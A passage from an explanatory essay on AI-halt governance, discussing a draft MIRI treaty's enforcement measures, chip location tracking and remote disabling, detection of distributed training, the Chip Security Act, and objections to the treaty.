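Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a country outside the treaty. If that country started a banned training run, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The attacking member would have to explain its actions publicly, stop when the threat ended and take no territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

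The draft allows force against attempts to build superintelligence, which it defines to include any unauthorised training run above its limits. A country could therefore become a lawful target for training a model smaller than some that anyone can download today, although the attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

A member could leave with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop its programme.

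### Which tools exist

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the abilities governments would need for a halt and grades how ready each one is. The table shows some of them.

| Purpose | No technical obstacle | Significant work needed | Not yet at the prototype stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres | Gathering chips in declared sites | Chips that verify their own location |
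| Checking and stopping training | Setting FLOP limits; monitoring or restricting whole data centres | Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Limits built into chips; monitoring by software |
| Limiting new chips | Detecting new factories; shutting factories down | Inspecting factories; controlling their equipment | Checking that new chips contain agreed controls |
| Limiting the spread of weights | Restricting publication; choosing who may use a model | Protecting weights from theft | Models that run only on particular hardware |
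| Limiting the spread of methods | Keeping track of key researchers | Defining and banning dangerous research | |

The measures in the first column cover much of what a halt needs and face no technical obstacle, but they are not all in place. On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister was still asking Washington who had imported Nvidia chips into his country.

It is simple to stop people using a model that runs only in known data centres, because somebody can switch the data centres off. Barnett and colleagues doubt that anyone could shut down a model that had spread across large numbers of personal computers. They mention cutting off parts of the electricity grid as a subject for research, which suggests there would be few good options.

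Controls inside chips would take longest. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop controls that could withstand secret cheating by a capable state, though weaker versions might take only months. Producing new chips or modifying old ones could then take another one to four years. Until then, a halt would depend on having people inside the buildings that house the chips.

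### Controls inside chips

Checking a chip's location has advanced fastest, mainly because the United States wants to stop smuggling. One method is to have a server at a known place send the chip a message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be less than about 100 kilometres away. A chip in Johor could reply to a server in Singapore that fast. If smugglers took the chip to Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, its reply would take at least 25 milliseconds.

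CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judges that such a system would be affordable and would give investigators useful leads. It also warns that the system's shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention. The report recommends having a neutral operator run the servers and using physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

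In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that tracks the location of its AI chips. Customers could choose whether to use it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. A year later, shortly before its chief executive was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States to use the tool, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The US Commerce Department will be able to audit the results.

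Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters fit advanced chips with some means of detecting diversion. By 9 December 2026 the House had put it into its final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was expecting to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by Rehman (2026), points out that the version a House committee passed in March gave officials up to a year to impose the requirement and let them choose periodic audits instead of electronic checks. An operator that can predict the date of an audit can move the chips beforehand.

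The industry objects publicly that the technology may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia made its own tool compulsory a few weeks later, which supports Foster's account.

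Even a perfect location check would not have revealed the problem in Johor, where the chips were in the approved building but the customers were in China. The version of the bill that Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026) offered in June would at least direct officials to study ways to detect illegal access to chips as well as illegal movement of them.

Remote disabling would give a government much more power. The draft treaty would let the Executive Council switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Scher and colleagues mention two stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently shuts down the other's clusters, or chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing a licence. Either option would immediately stop the chips from training or running models, wherever they were, though any checkpoints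 would survive.

Nvidia denies that its chips contain a "kill switch" (Wccftech, *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*, 2025). Chinese officials have warned the company against tracking features and possible backdoors, according to Vietnam Star. When the Senate moved in July 2026 to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill, Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

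Beijing's suspicion is reasonable. The same chips run ordinary services for banks and hospitals, so a rival who held the switch, or a criminal who learned to operate it, could threaten far more than one dangerous training run. A switch that both sides held would be fairer, but it would double the number of governments that could misuse it or lose control of it. China could also respond to an American switch by relying on its own chips, which the switch could not turn off.

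### Training across many sites

A run spread across many small sites could continue if any one of them were shut down. The draft treaty originally banned unapproved training over such networks, but it required registration mainly on the basis of computing speed, so each site could stay below the limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulates these networks by extrapolating from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried. In response, MIRI added a second limit, which requires a cluster to register if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites.

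An operation of that kind would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians to set up and maintain each one. MIRI expects that some technicians would reveal the operation, that inspectors who found one site could trace others, and that few unregistered chips would be available. It concludes that the operation would be very unlikely to stay secret.

That seems right for a network so large, if registration has gone well. But a network would be easier to hide if developers learned to train capable models with fewer chips, which is one reason the draft restricts research. By one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match Grok 4 with 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's limit, less than six years after Grok 4 was trained.

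### Less demanding agreements

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an early stage in which the United States and China set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange information about their most powerful systems and announce major training runs in advance. Neither country would gain the power to stop the other's run, but each would have weeks or months to object to it, instead of learning about the model when it came out.

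They could also inspect each other without creating an international body. Under the START I treaty, which took effect in 1994, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's weapons sites hundreds of times, and the two countries shared data from missile tests. A similar treaty for AI could limit training without restricting research. It would suit two countries that distrust each other and have most of the chips, but it would leave out the developers that Scher and colleagues expect to catch up within a couple of years.

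The International Atomic Energy Agency is the usual model for a wider system. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Countries may run reactors as long as they let the agency check that they are not diverting material to weapons. A similar agency for AI could let developers train large models under inspection, which would be easier to accept than a ban.

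The IAEA can report a violation, but it cannot shut down a reactor. An AI agency with the same powers could only report a dangerous run in Abu Dhabi to the Emirati or American government and would depend on one of them to stop it. It would also have less time than the IAEA, because making a bomb from diverted material takes much longer than training past a FLOP limit on a large cluster.

Barnett and colleagues suggest stopping only the production of new AI chips. Rivals could check this easily without inspecting data centres, because advanced chip factories are few, large and hard to hide. But developers would keep the chips they already had. Barnett and colleagues made the proposal in 2025, when they expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years, so each year's delay makes it less useful.

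Instead of signing a treaty, governments could threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. *Superintelligence Strategy*, one such proposal described by Barnett and colleagues, calls the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Governments could already do much of this, but a country might mistake an ordinary training run for a dangerous one, and sabotage that missed the checkpoints would only delay the project.

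### Objections to the MIRI treaty

The treaty would be weakest against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. The Executive Council approves challenge inspections by consensus, so each could veto inspections on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, is stricter, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. The treaty's council also decides by consensus whether a member has broken the rules. If the United States cheated, it could block a finding against itself, and China's remaining options would be to leave the treaty or to attack American data centres on its own authority.

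Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to rely on their own intelligence agencies, which would watch each other with or without a treaty. They also argue that a government that understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence even in secret. Abecassis compares the treaty to alliances that former enemies have formed against a common threat. This answers the objection only if both governments are convinced of the danger. If one came to think that superintelligence was safe, or that it could control one, the treaty would give that government a strong reason to cheat and give its rival a legal argument for bombing it.

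Governments could also abuse the treaty, which would have them track researchers, concentrate computing in monitored buildings and decide which studies scientists may publish. Scher and colleagues admit the risk, but argue that without a treaty a handful of people at one company might control a superintelligence, which would be worse. They propose narrow powers, oversight by several countries and protection for whistleblowers. The restrictions on research could fail in American courts. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such a ban was constitutional.

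Companies would also have reason to fear for their secrets, since Chinese officials would read American developers' code before approving a run. The draft allows this only under supervision and forbids the officials to take away data or storage devices, but they could still remember good ideas from the code.

The world would also lose whatever benefits better models might have brought. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, and the technical body could exempt projects such as medical software and self-driving cars from the limits. Scher and colleagues accept that the remaining loss would be large and that the United States would give up its lead, but they think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who replied put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI ever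 outperformed humans at every task. Most of those who gave lower odds would presumably prefer a smaller sacrifice, such as advance notice of large runs or inspections without a ban.
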